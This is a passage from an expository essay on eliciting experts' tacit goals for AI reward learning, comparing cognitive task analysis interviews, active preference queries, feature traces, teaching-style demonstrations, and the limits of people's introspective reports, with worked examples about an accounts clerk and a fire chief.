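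Klein and MacGregor also recorded changes in how the expert understood the situation. In an "elaboration", the existing goals become more specific, as probably happened when the chief heard about the jet fuel. In a "shift", new goals replace the old ones, as when a commander realises that a building can't be saved and starts getting people out. The burning sewer doesn't fit either description neatly. The chief still had to put out the tanker fire, and he called for help because two separate problems were more than he could direct. He would probably have done the same for a different second problem, even without an explosion.

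Hypothetical questions often come last, along with the question of how a less experienced officer might have acted. The printed account doesn't include the chief's answers to these, but one of his decisions shows why they would be useful. He refused to let his crews advance on the fire until the protective streams were in place. An interviewer could ask whether he would have sent someone in sooner if the driver had still been in the cab. If he would have, then a rescue could justify more danger to the crew, and if not, his limit on that danger was closer to absolute. No recording of this fire could settle the question, because the driver was already out.

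Answers to hypothetical questions can also help quantify a trade-off. The clerk's hurried payment of $800 to an old supplier showed only that the supplier's goodwill was worth at least $8 to her. Suppose she says she would hold a $20,000 invoice on the same terms, where the expected loss is $200. If she is weighing goodwill against losses, and her answer is accurate, the goodwill is worth between $8 and $200 to her.

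Brown and colleagues describe a later version of the method with four "sweeps". After the expert gives an account, the interviewer retells it from notes and invites corrections while they build the timeline together. The interviewer then asks detailed questions, followed by hypothetical ones. In one study, emergency commanders imagined a Hollywood film of the incident and named the scenes it would need, which helped them identify the turning points.

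In another study, hospital consultants described difficult referrals to intensive care. The interviewers ended by asking how a novice might have acted, what the consultants would do differently with hindsight, and what they would advise others to do. Consultants often suggested changes to the hospital, such as having other departments talk routinely with patients about their wishes. These answers describe what the consultants think ought to happen, which may differ from what they were trying to do at the time, so a developer should store the two separately.

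### Matching the question to the gap

A 2011 review that Militello cites classified more than 100 CTA methods. The table lists six, including the CDM, each with a question that an analyst using it might ask the accounts clerk.

| Method | Question for the clerk | Gap it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Critical decision method | What first made you suspect that caller? | Unrecorded cues and rare events |
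| Thinking aloud | What is going through your mind as you check this invoice? | Reasoning between recorded actions |
| Knowledge audit | When did the system approve an invoice that you thought was wrong? | Cues and exceptions missing from the manual |
| PARI | Why are you holding this invoice, and what did the last check tell you? | Several objectives that fit the same action |
| Goal-directed task analysis | What are you trying to achieve, and what do you need to know to achieve it? | Goals that never show in behaviour |
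| Abstraction hierarchy | What is this check for, and what else serves that purpose? | Limits that the work has never tested |

Experts think aloud while they work, so the method doesn't depend on memory. An analyst records the clerk's remarks and sorts them into categories. For the employee who waited nine seconds before choosing a menu item, the remarks might reveal what she was considering, provided she could put her thoughts into words. The method suits slow, deliberate work, such as tracing an error through a ledger. It works less well for recognition, and an analyst who relies on it may mostly collect the parts of the job that fit if-then rules, because people find those easiest to state.

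The knowledge audit belongs to a set of simpler interviews called *applied cognitive task analysis* (ACTA). Militello led the team that developed them over two and a half years for the US Navy, which wanted its instructors and course designers to conduct interviews themselves. New interviewers find it hard to help an expert choose a rich incident, so in the knowledge audit they ask for several short examples, each showing a different kind of skill. *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis* (Hoffman, 2005) gives a version in which the interviewer asks about times when the expert improvised, noticed something wrong, or trusted their own judgement over the equipment.

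Hoffman also describes a weather forecaster who predicted when fog would lift by looking towards the city centre and counting the floors she could see. If the tenth floor was still hidden at ten in the morning, she expected no take-offs until after lunch. Nobody would put that rule in an official procedure, and a recording of her computer screen would not show the view from her window.

ACTA's other two interviews do parts of the same job in less time. For a *task diagram*, the expert divides the work into three to six steps and marks those that need difficult thinking. This takes 20 minutes or less, and a developer could use the diagram to decide which parts of a recording most need explaining. In a *simulation interview*, the expert works through a staged case and then answers questions about it, so the interviewer doesn't have to find an incident or reconstruct a timeline.

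Researchers working for the US Air Force developed PARI (precursor, action, result, interpretation) to study how technicians find faults in aircraft electronics. Typically one expert sets a fault for another, who gives a reason for each test, carries it out, hears the result and says what it means. A demonstration contains the action and often the result, but not the reason or the interpretation. The reason can help a developer choose between objectives that fit the same action. If the clerk says she holds invoices above $10,000 to leave time for fraud checks, the developer has grounds to prefer that explanation to the one about keeping cash in the bank, although the clerk could have both purposes.

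Mica Endsley, who studies how pilots and other operators keep track of events, developed goal-directed task analysis. The analyst first asks for the main goals of the job, divides them into smaller ones, then asks which decisions each goal requires and what information each decision needs. The result is closer to the outline of a reward function than a CDM account is. But the method depends on people being able to list their goals, and the business students who tried this for important decisions of their own left out more than half. The list also has no weights, so the clerk may name both prompt payment and fraud prevention without saying how much delay she would accept to avoid a given loss.

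An abstraction hierarchy describes the work rather than any one worker. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer, devised it while studying how people operate complex industrial plants. The hierarchy arranges a system in levels, with its purposes at the top, followed by its priorities, its general functions and, at the bottom, its equipment. The level above an item shows what it is for, and the level below shows how the system achieves it. In the clerk's office, obeying sanctions law would appear near the top even if no sanctioned company had ever sent an invoice.

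According to Hoffman, analysts get much of this kind of description from documents and use experts to confirm and refine it. Documents also leave things out, as the forecaster's fog rule shows. Hoffman adds that people in complex jobs often depart from official procedures, so a hierarchy based on the manual may include rules that nobody follows. If a developer penalized every violation of the written rules, the resulting system could follow the manual but get less done than the clerk.

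### Do the answers hold up?

In 1998 Robert Hoffman, Beth Crandall and Nigel Shadbolt reviewed the evidence on the reliability of the CDM. Militello's summary cites research in which people described incidents the same way three and five months after their first interview, and studies in which separate analysts agreed on how to code the same interviews. As evidence that the content was right, the reviewers pointed to the nurses who had independently judged the neonatal findings accurate.

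People can give a consistent account of an incident and still be wrong about it. Klein and MacGregor note that people have usually thought about and discussed a critical incident many times before the interview. This may help them remember it, but it could also fix a mistaken version in their minds, which they would repeat just as consistently five months later. Agreement between analysts doesn't show that the account is true either, because both are reading the same one. A better test would compare interviews with independent records, such as a log of the clerk's work. If she remembers checking the bank details before the call and the log shows that she checked them afterwards, her explanation of why she was suspicious deserves less trust.

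Klein and MacGregor also found it particularly difficult to obtain the cues behind fast, recognition-based decisions. Cues were easier to obtain when the expert had time to deliberate, so the method probably recovers less about the decisions that experts find hardest to explain unaided. The analysts also had to infer a good deal about how an expert had made each decision.

Militello lists 27 journal articles from 2000 to 2022 that used ACTA, on subjects ranging from nurses' prescribing to rugby. This wide use shows that the interviews are practical in many fields, but it provides little evidence of how accurate the answers are.

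Brown and colleagues say that the interviewer's role is to find out how the expert reached a choice, not to judge the choice. A developer who wants the expert's objective, however, must separate preferences from mistakes, and the expert's answers can help with this in a way that behaviour cannot. The trainee nurse who turned up the incubator's heat might have told an interviewer that she thought the infant was simply cold. That would be evidence that she misjudged the infant's condition, not that she was indifferent to infection. The developer would still have to assume that she was answering honestly, but this is a much weaker assumption than that she never makes mistakes.

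### How many experts, and how many hours?

Interviewing one expert is seldom enough. In 1994 Chao and Salvendy recorded six expert programmers as they worked on difficult faults, then asked them to explain their procedures. No single programmer reported more than 41 per cent of the diagnostic actions, 53 per cent of the debugging actions or 29 per cent of the interpretations. Together, the six reported 87, 88 and 62 per cent.

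If all six programmers had matched the best individual figures and each had omitted items at random, together they would have covered about 96, 99 and 87 per cent. The actual totals were lower, especially for interpretations. Some programmers may have reported much less than the best one did, or the group may have tended to omit the same things. Interviewing more programmers will eventually make up for poor individual reports, but if everyone omits the same interpretations, asking a new kind of question should help more than interviewing a seventh programmer.

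Interviews take far more work than running recording software. Klein and MacGregor's guide allows about two hours for each officer. The study of emergency commanders that Brown and colleagues describe had 31 participants and more than 51 hours of interviews, or about an hour and 40 minutes each. Suppose that two people attend each interview, one to ask questions and one to take notes, and that transcription and coding each take four hours per hour of recording. The study would require about 510 hours of work, or 13 working weeks for one person.

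Interviewers also need time to prepare, because they must know the field well enough to follow the expert. Militello says that reading, studying training manuals and talking to people in the field may take several weeks. Analysis can then fall behind the interviewing. The study of anaesthesiologists in simulated crises may have produced as much as 272 hours of interviews, and the researchers analysed only about a sixth of them.

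Applied Cognitive Task Analysis (ACTA) reduces the training that interviewers need. Militello tested it with 23 psychology graduate students who had never done cognitive task analysis. Twelve interviewed firefighters and 11 interviewed naval electronic-warfare technicians. Psychologists and specialists in each field rated the material without knowing which group a student had been in. After a six-hour workshop, students could obtain accurate and relevant information about how the experts thought and turn it into training materials. This finding alone doesn't show how much better ACTA is than an ordinary conversation with a cooperative expert.

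The *recent case walkthrough*, a shortened CDM that Hoffman recommends for learning about a new field, probably takes the least effort. The interviewer asks about the expert's most recent problem, builds a timeline and adds a few questions. Because the expert doesn't choose the most memorable case, a set of these walkthroughs should also give a fairer picture of ordinary work.

### Evidence from training

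The best numerical evidence for CTA comes from courses based on it. In 2013 Tofel-Grehl and Feldon combined the results of 20 studies, containing 56 comparisons between CTA-based training and other training. Brown and colleagues quote the overall effect as a *Hedges' g* of 0.871, which is large for a change in how people are taught. Hedges' g is the difference between the two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation within the groups, with a correction for small samples. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with CTA-based training would score higher than about 81 per cent of the people with other training.

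The 56 comparisons may overstate what the interviews themselves contributed. They are not independent, since each study supplied nearly three on average. A team that interviews experts at length may also put more effort into the rest of its course. Researchers sometimes base the test on the same interviews as the lessons, as Campbell and colleagues did with the cricothyrotomy checklist. Patients' results are less open to that objection. Militello reports that training based on CTA interviews improved paediatricians' recognition of sepsis and their patients' outcomes.

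These trials measured how well people learned, not whether a machine's reward function or policy improved, and the result might not carry over. A new officer who hears that the chief held his crews back until protective streams were in place will realise that he did this to keep them safe, and can probably think of exceptions. A reward function would contain only the penalty a developer wrote down, and the interview doesn't supply the size of that penalty.

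Cues recovered through interviews might be more useful to a machine than to a student. Once an interview has identified mottled skin as a sign of infection, a hospital can photograph thousands of infants and use an algorithm to estimate how much the sign matters. A student who hears about it in a lecture still has to learn what it looks like.

Klein and MacGregor used the CDM to develop a US Air Force expert system about how well structures survive blast waves, which meant asking experts what patterns they saw in data tracings. In another project, a sponsor was considering an expert system for work done by skilled data analysts. Klein and MacGregor gave the sponsor short case studies of how the analysts worked, and the sponsor abandoned the project after learning what their expertise involved.

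## How a learning system can ask for what is missing

Interviews take weeks of skilled work, and the interviewer has to guess which answers a learning algorithm will need. Some systems instead work out what the demonstrations leave open and ask the expert about that. Often the question is a choice between two options, so the expert doesn't have to put anything into words.

### Choices as evidence

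Suppose a system shows the accounts clerk two ways of handling an invoice and asks which is better. Each is a *trajectory*, ξ, meaning a sequence of states and actions, and *r*(ξ) is its total reward. The usual model of her answer is the noisy expert again:

P(she picks ξ₁) = exp(β *r*(ξ₁)) / [ exp(β *r*(ξ₁)) + exp(β *r*(ξ₂)) ]

Here β is the inverse of the temperature, so a higher value means more consistent choices.

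*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) showed that the same formula covers many other kinds of feedback. For each kind, the developer has to specify what else the person could have done and what robot behaviour each of those options stands for.

| What the person does | What else she could have done | What her choice implies |
|---|---|---|
| Picks one of two trajectories | Pick the other | The one she picked has the higher reward |
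| Demonstrates the task | Demonstrate any other trajectory | Hers has a higher reward than the others |
| Pushes the robot's arm | Push it any other way | The path her push produces beats the paths other pushes would produce |
| Switches the robot off | Leave it running | Stopping there beats carrying on |
| Rates the behaviour good or bad | Give the other rating | It was better or worse than she expected |

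Ratings are easy to misread. Jeon and colleagues cite evidence that people judge a robot against their expectations, so its tenth attempt may get a worse rating than an identical first attempt. An algorithm that treated each rating as a fixed score would wrongly infer that the tenth attempt was worse.

Comparisons also avoid the problem of the fire commander who never thought of the better option, because both options are in front of him.

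A learner can combine several kinds of feedback by multiplying their probabilities, if the pieces of feedback are independent given the reward. In the environments Jeon and colleagues tested, demonstrations were the most informative feedback early on, and comparisons became more useful later for fine-tuning. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) also recommends using demonstrations before choosing comparisons. But the best order can depend on the person. According to *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), an inconsistent demonstrator will often give one of many middling trajectories that reveal little. A comparison can leave those trajectories out, but it may be about something the person doesn't care about.

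### Choosing the question

An *active* learner assigns a probability to each candidate reward function and picks the question whose answer should narrow the set most. In the jammed door example, the woman's true reward was 0 for going through the door and 10 for the next step to Goal, while the algorithm had learned 5 for each. Both reward functions gave 6 for the detour. Suppose the learner considers these two functions equally likely and β is 1.

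Asking her to choose between the routes with the door open is useless, because both rewards predict the same choice. But suppose the learner asks, "If the door were jammed and you had time for two steps, would you push it twice or take the detour?" Two pushes earn 0 under the true reward and 10 under the learned one. The probability that she chooses the detour is 99.8 per cent under the true reward and 1.8 per cent under the learned one. If she chooses it, the probability the learner assigns to the true reward rises from 50 to 98.2 per cent.

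A popular method for picking questions, called *volume removal*, chooses the one whose answer should eliminate the most candidate objectives. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Asking Easy Questions* that the best question by this criterion is a choice between two identical options, even though the answer reveals nothing about what the person wants. The method favours questions whose answers are hard to predict, and a choice between identical options is as hard to predict as possible.

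They use *information gain* instead:

information gain = uncertainty about her answer − uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew her reward

The second term is large when the person herself would find the choice difficult. The table scores five possible questions for the woman at Start. Learning which of two equally likely rewards is hers would provide exactly one bit of information.

| Question | Picks the first option, true reward | Picks the first option, learned reward | Volume removal score | Information gain (bits) |
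|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door open: go through, or detour? | 98.2% | 98.2% | 0.04 | 0 |
| Door jammed: push once, or detour? | 0.2% | 26.9% | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Door jammed: push nine times and then detour, or detour now? | 50% | Nearly 100% | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Door jammed: push twice, or detour? | 0.2% | 98.2% | 0.4999 | 0.92 |
| Detour, or detour? | 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 0 |

Volume removal scores the last question slightly higher than the one that works. The nine-push question is mediocre because a woman who has the true reward and doesn't mind delay has no reason to prefer either option.

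In practice, volume removal seldom reaches its absurd optimum, but it does produce hard questions. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a robot learning how fast a person wants it to reach for a plate, from 0 to 10 metres per second. It asks whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1, which splits the range in half, but nobody can answer that. If people prefer whichever speed is closer to their ideal, asking about 2 and 8 would split the range at the same point and be much easier to answer.

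Fifteen people tried both methods in two simulations, and 12 people tried them with a real robot. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced them. People found the information-gain questions easier in all three settings. In the simulations, they also preferred the behaviour the system learned from those questions.

The same approach could measure one of the clerk's trade-offs. Her earlier answers imply that she values an old supplier's goodwill at between $8 and $200. The learner could ask about an invoice with an expected fraud loss of $104, the midpoint, and keep halving the range with each answer. Five consistent answers would leave a range $6 wide. But as the questions approach the true value, the clerk becomes nearly indifferent and her answers become nearly random. Bıyık and colleagues derived a rule for stopping when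 no possible question's information gain exceeds the penalty for asking it.

These methods choose among candidate objectives the learner already has. If none of them accounts for sanctions, the learner will have no reason to ask the clerk about a sanctioned company.

### Teaching a feature the robot lacks

The low confidence of the robot that carried cups too high showed that something was missing, but not what it was. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) added a way to supply what was missing.

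In one example, a robot arm carries a cup over a laptop and a person pushes the arm away. None of the robot's features explains the push, so the robot asks for *feature traces*. To give one, the person places the arm directly above the laptop, where the missing feature is strongest, and moves it away until the distance seems safe. She repeats this in several directions and from several heights.

Every earlier position in a trace should have more of the feature than every later one, so a trace with 39 positions supplies 741 ordered pairs. Ten such traces supply 7,410, plus 90 pairs that treat the starting points as having equal amounts of the feature, and the end points likewise. A small neural network learns from these pairs to score each position, using the same formula as for choices between trajectories. The robot then adds the score to its objective with a weight of zero and uses the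 push it couldn't explain earlier to adjust that weight.

Bobu and colleagues compared this method with learning a whole reward function from demonstrations, in three tasks where the robot lacked one feature. Their method came closer to the true reward at every amount of data tested, even though the demonstrations were longer. In a separate study, 12 people with technical backgrounds taught three features in a simulator. The features they taught were much closer in quality to an expert's than to random ones, and rewards learned with them were better than rewards learned from an expert's demonstrations.

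The researchers had told these people which features to teach. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether people can teach a feature they know only implicitly, the case that matters most for tacit knowledge. People may well be able to, since a trace requires only an ordering. A nurse who can't say what "look of the baby" means might still be able to arrange photographs of infants from most to least worrying, provided the photographs showed whatever she was responding to.

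*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) presents a method that does not use separate feature traces. The paper reports that, in tests with a simulated human who knew the correct reward, this method performed better than feature expansive learning when features were missing.

Moving the robot can also leave it unclear which object mattered. If a cup stands next to the laptop, any movement away from one is also a movement away from the other. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, keep the robot's path fixed and let the person rearrange the scene until the path is acceptable. If the person moves the laptop and leaves the cup, the laptop must be the problem. In their tests, none of the models could identify the laptop from movements of the robot. One identified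 it from edits to the scene, while two others learned to avoid too wide an area. The researchers made all the edits themselves, so they haven't yet shown that other people would make useful ones.

A learning system could similarly show the clerk a $12,000 invoice that she has put on hold and ask her to change one detail so that she would pay it today. If she changes "supplier unverified" to "verified", the hold was probably for fraud checks. If she changes the bank balance, it was probably to conserve cash.

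### Showing instead of doing

The clerk could also make her ordinary demonstrations more informative if she knew that a system was learning from them. Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that she simply does her job as well as she can. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead treats the problem as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is, so both can benefit if she teaches the robot.

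"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" gives an example in which a woman and a robot make office supplies. The woman values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. She makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.52 and the robot initially considers every value equally likely. If she does what is best for her own two items, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot infers only that θ is above 0.5. Those values average 0.75, so it makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 1, and the robot infers that she values the two about equally. It then makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.04 on her own items but gains about 3.2 overall. The robot's method of inference is the same in both cases, and only her demonstration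 changes.

People do seem to teach in this way without instruction. Ho, Littman and colleagues, in *Showing versus Doing*, modelled a teacher who chooses a trajectory according to what an observer would conclude from it:

P(show ξ | *r*) is proportional to P(observer infers *r* | ξ)^α

where a larger α means a more single-minded teacher. They then ran two experiments with 60 people each. In the first, people moved across a grid to one of three goals, either to collect rewards or to show a partner which goal was correct. Up to three times for each of two goals, they could choose a route that made the goal clear early. People who were showing did so 1.82 times on average, compared with 1.05 for people who were just doing the task.

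In the second experiment, some coloured tiles took away points and others were harmless. People doing the task took an efficient route to the reward, which revealed little about the colours off that route. People demonstrating the task made detours to step on harmless colours, and sometimes went back and forth over them. A standard algorithm learned the tiles' values better from these demonstrations, even though it assumed that the people were simply doing the task.

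A learner that knows it is being taught can also draw conclusions from what the teacher avoids. Suppose orange tiles lie off the direct route. Someone who is just doing the task steps on one 5 per cent of the time if orange is harmless and 1 per cent if it is dangerous, so not stepping on one raises the probability that orange is dangerous only from 50 to 51 per cent. Someone teaching the task steps on orange 80 per cent of the time if it is harmless and 2 per cent if it is dangerous, so not stepping on it raises the probability from 50 to 83 per cent. A learner that mistook ordinary work for teaching would make the larger update and infer many limits that don't exist.

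Teaching could reveal limits that don't show in routine behaviour. For example, the courier who never uses the lane behind the school could drive up to it, stop, and turn back. Ho, Cushman and colleagues describe how pauses, repetitions and exaggerations take on special meaning when both people know that one is demonstrating something to the other.

This depends on the expert knowing what the learner lacks. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) points out that teaching a robot well may be harder than doing the task well, because the person also has to think about how the robot learns. The surgeons who left out about 60 per cent of the steps in an emergency operation did so even though they knew they were teaching.

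### Adding a few words

A comparison shows which option the expert prefers but not why. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) added a question about which feature mattered most to the person's choice. With simulated answers, the system learned the true reward much faster, especially when people were fully aware of their own reward. Experts who can't identify the cues they use would presumably help less.

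Instructions can also supply what demonstrations leave out. In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) studied a robot arm that hands over a coffee mug near a table, a laptop and a person. The robot represents each moment with 19 numbers. A single demonstration of a curved path could mean that the robot should avoid the laptop, stay near the person or do something else. Given the instruction "Stay away from the laptop", a language model can mark which of the 19 numbers are relevant. During training, the algorithm randomly changes the irrelevant numbers and penalises the reward function if its output changes too.

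On average, the method needed 4.7 times less data than one that simply gave the reward function the instruction as an extra input. Deleting the irrelevant numbers worked badly when the language model chose them, probably because it sometimes deleted one that mattered. Evidence from the demonstrations can correct such a mistake only if the number was penalized rather than deleted.

People often give vaguer instructions, such as "Stay away" or just "Table". Hwang and colleagues gave a language model such an instruction, along with the demonstrated path and the shortest path between the same two points, and asked it to explain how the two paths differed. Its suggestions included the right instruction 76.4 per cent of the time. With only three objects and two directions to choose from, guessing would have been right about 40 per cent of the time if both kinds of vague instruction were equally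 common.

The clarified instructions improved the learned rewards, but the test was somewhat generous because the researchers ran the clarification five times and trained on the most accurate run. A developer who didn't already know the right answers couldn't have identified that run. Even with clear instructions, about a fifth of the numbers that the language model marked as relevant were irrelevant.

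Whether words help also depends on what the teacher and learner can both perceive. Telling a system to watch for mottled skin doesn't help if it has only the temperature chart. *Show or Tell?* found that, in a teaching game, differences in what the teacher and learner perceived hurt explanations more than demonstrations, although demonstrations were less likely to convey nuance.

### Giving a model an expert's decisions

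If a few words of instruction can improve a reward function, an expert's reasons might directly improve a language model's work. *Bridging the Novice-Expert Gap via Models of Decision-Making* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested this in maths tutoring, where novice tutors often respond poorly to children's mistakes.

The researchers began with cognitive task analysis. Experienced teachers rewrote novices' replies and met a researcher each week to discuss what they had noticed, how they wanted to react and why. From these discussions the researchers developed a scheme of three decisions a tutor makes before replying: what kind of error the student made, which strategy to use, and what the strategy is for. For example, a child who answers 11 to "What is 15 − 6?" might have guessed or made a careless slip, and the tutor might ask a question to diagnose the mistake or to hint at it. Two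 of the teachers helped develop the scheme and two others checked it.

Teachers then recorded their decisions and replies for 700 real tutoring conversations with children in first to fifth grade. The researchers used 210 of these for testing. Three language models wrote replies under four conditions: with no decisions, with the experts' decisions, with the model's own decisions from the same lists, and with random ones. Other teachers, who didn't know where the replies came from, compared 40 replies from each condition with the novice's original. The table gives their average ratings, where 0 means no better than the novice and 2 means much better.

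| Decisions supplied | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| The experts' | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| The model's own | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.70 |
| Random | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.35 |

Replies that the experts wrote themselves averaged 1.02. GPT-4's replies approached that score when it was given the experts' decisions and scored much lower with random ones, so the content of the decisions mattered. But GPT-4 did just as well when it made the decisions itself. The list of things to decide, which came out of the interviews, may therefore have helped it more than the experts' judgement about each child. That would make developers' work easier, because a handful of teachers produced the list in a few months, while experts would have to keep recording decisions for every new case. The weaker GPT-3.5 couldn't use the list in this way. It mostly chose to correct the mistake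 directly, and its replies got worse.

The result doesn't show that GPT-4 had the same aims as the experts. Its decisions were less varied than theirs, and the raters judged only whether a reply seemed useful, caring and human, and whether they would prefer to use it. In the subtraction example, the expert counted down from 15 with the child, while GPT-4, using its own decisions, asked whether the child was sure and suggested trying again. Both replies are reasonable, but they serve different purposes. The study didn't measure what the children learned. Today's models are also far stronger than the three it tested, so the gaps may now be smaller.

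### Language models as interviewers

Researchers were automating parts of the expert interview long before language models. *A Multi-Disciplinary Review of Knowledge Acquisition Methods* (Leu and Abbass, 2018) describes work dating from the 1990s in which programs copied the established methods of human interviewers. A language model can also respond to an unexpected answer with a question nobody wrote in advance.

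In 2023 Belinda Li and colleagues had language models question people about their preferences on topics such as which articles to recommend and when an action is morally acceptable. The answers were often more informative than instructions people wrote or examples they labelled. People also said the questions raised considerations they hadn't thought of, which is encouraging because the business students forgot to list many of their own objectives. However, these questions were about people's opinions on fairly everyday matters. A nurse's recognition of infection is a harder subject, and an interviewer would probably have to take her through real cases to learn how she does it.

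A model interviewing the clerk could ask about hundreds of invoices and use information gain to choose which ones. But it could also ask her leading questions, as Cooke and Breedin warned that human interviewers can. If it asks whether she checks each supplier against the sanctions list and she wrongly says yes, the record will describe the model's idea of good practice instead of what she does. It would be safer to begin with "Tell me about the last supplier you refused to pay."

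Experts can also write their standards as a *rubric*, a list of criteria with points for each, like those in the Snorkel data set. A language model can score finished work against the rubric, and the total can serve as the reward. Suppose the clerk gives 5 points for matching an invoice to an order, 3 for checking the bank details and 2 for paying on time. Checking the bank details is then worth more than paying on time, a trade-off that interviews usually leave unsettled.

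The developer can test those points by asking the clerk to compare cases. Under this rubric, an invoice paid late after a check scores 8, and one paid on time without a check scores 7. If the clerk prefers the second because she has dealt with the supplier for ten years, the rubric lacks a criterion or has the wrong weights, and the developer knows what to ask her about.

### When a plausible guess fills the gap

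Language models can supply some of what an expert leaves out because they are trained on so much text about how people live and work. Most of them will have learned from it that a clerk shouldn't pay a sanctioned company, that a robot shouldn't knock over a vase, and that tetracycline stains children's teeth. A language model is therefore a convenient source of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be necessary, and probably quite a good one for widely shared norms.

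It is a worse source for how experts differ from one another or from the textbook. A model trained on the medical literature of the time would have missed some of the neonatal nurses' cues, and might have got others backwards by relying on the signs in adults. A model also could not have learned the weather forecaster's private rule about fog.

Relying on a language model's guess about an expert's purpose is most dangerous where the demonstrations provide no evidence about it. Suppose the model assigns a 90 per cent probability to the clerk holding large invoices for fraud checks, and 10 per cent to her holding them to conserve cash. Both explanations fit everything she does in ordinary months equally well, so after another thousand invoices from such months the probability will still be 90 per cent, a figure that comes entirely from the model. If this office happens to be short of cash,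 the system will be wrong about her purpose, and nothing in the record will correct it.

The system could correct this mistake by asking the clerk what she would do with a large invoice she has already verified, in a month when cash is short. Suppose she gives the answer that matches her purpose 95 per cent of the time. If she says she would hold the invoice, the probability of the fraud explanation falls from 90 to 32 per cent. A second, independent answer of the same kind lowers it to about 2 per cent.

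But a system that asks only when the expected information is worth the clerk's time may never ask the question. If the two explanations are equally likely, the answer is expected to provide 0.71 bits of information. If the language model assigns one of them a probability of 90 per cent, that falls to 0.30 bits. At 99.9 per cent it is only 0.004 bits, so the system would skip the question and act on the guess. Developers who use a language model's assumptions therefore need to check how often it is right when it assigns such a high probability. Hwang and colleagues' model failed to suggest the right instruction about a quarter of the time, in a scene with only three objects to choose from.

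## What questioning the expert cannot recover

A developer may still have the wrong objective for the accounts clerk's job after recordings, interviews and well-chosen comparisons. The clerk may be mistaken about why she decides as she does. She may be worse at part of the job than she and her colleagues believe. Or she may apply a standard that nobody has managed to put into words. These problems need different checks, and a longer interview may reveal none of them.

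### Mistaken reasons

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) collected experiments in which people misreported what had influenced them. In one, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers picked the one on the far right more than three times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and nearly everybody said no when asked directly whether it could have mattered.

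Nisbett and Wilson argued that people in this situation make a plausible guess based on their general beliefs about why anyone chooses stockings. Their evidence was that outsiders who had only heard an experiment described gave much the same explanations as the participants. If experts also explain their choices this way, a colleague or a language model might be able to supply everything in the clerk's stated reason without watching her.

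The shoppers, though, had never compared the same stockings in different positions, so they couldn't notice that position affected them, and because the stockings were identical, they had no good reason to give for their choice. The clerk has handled thousands of invoices and has had some chance to notice her own habits. Still, although Klein helped invent the critical decision method, he and Kahneman accept that researchers can't expect people to explain their decisions accurately. They treat the interviews as evidence for inferring how an expert decides, rather than taking the answers at face value.

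People will even explain choices they didn't make. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the switch at the time on only about 13 per cent of these trials. On most of the others they gave reasons for the choice, such as one man who praised the earrings of a woman he had turned down. The researchers found hardly any difference between these explanations and those for real choices, and called the effect *choice blindness*.

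A $20,000 payment matters more to the clerk than a stranger's face did to the participants, so she would probably notice if an interviewer told her she had paid an invoice she had held. She is less likely to notice a small error in a written summary of her standards, and she might find the summary reasonable and defend it as hers.

Asking an expert to choose between cases without giving reasons avoids false explanations, but the influences those explanations leave out can still affect her choices. The stockings' position affected which ones people chose, so a system that offers her two options should vary which comes first. The numbers in a question can also affect the answer. Kahneman and Klein give the example of asking people whether the average German car costs more or less than a given figure, and then asking them to estimate the price. If the first question mentions $100,000 rather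 than $30,000, the estimates are likely to be about $35,000 higher, half the difference between the two figures. People confidently deny that the first number affected them.

If one learning system starts by asking the clerk whether a supplier's goodwill is worth a $180 expected loss, and another starts at $20, an effect of the same proportion would leave their estimates $80 apart. She knows her suppliers better than most people know car prices, so the real effect may be smaller. But researchers have found large effects of this kind in courtrooms and property sales, so experience doesn't seem to reliably protect against them. A developer could start some sequences of questions high and others low, and check whether they produce similar estimates.

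### What people say they weigh

Psychologists have also compared experts' accounts with their decisions. Researchers show a participant many cases, each described by the same few factors, and fit the weights that best reproduce the participant's decisions. The participant separately states how much weight they give each factor. Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed such studies in 1971 and found that people tended to overstate the weight they gave minor factors and understate their reliance on a few major ones. Slovic and two colleagues then studied stockbrokers and found that those with more years in the business described their own weights less accurately.

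Suppose the clerk says that she gives equal weight to the amount, the supplier's history and the bank details, but her decisions fit weights of 80, 15 and 5 per cent. One invoice is for an unusual amount and is otherwise fine. Another is for an ordinary amount, but the supplier has a poor history and has just changed banks. The second invoice is twice as suspicious as the first under her stated weights, but the first is four times as suspicious as the second under the fitted weights.

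Either the fitted or the stated weights could be closer to her objective. The fitted weights may reflect haste, and the stated weights may reflect what she would do with more time, like the considered diagnosis the hospital would prefer from the radiologist. The fitted weights can also be wrong because, if most large invoices come from new suppliers, her decisions will hardly show whether she is reacting to the invoice's size or to the supplier being new. Some of the apparent lack of insight may also come from how researchers asked. Around 1990, Barbara Reilly and Michael Doherty found that many people could pick out their own fitted weights from a set that included other people's.

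### Thinking aloud and explaining

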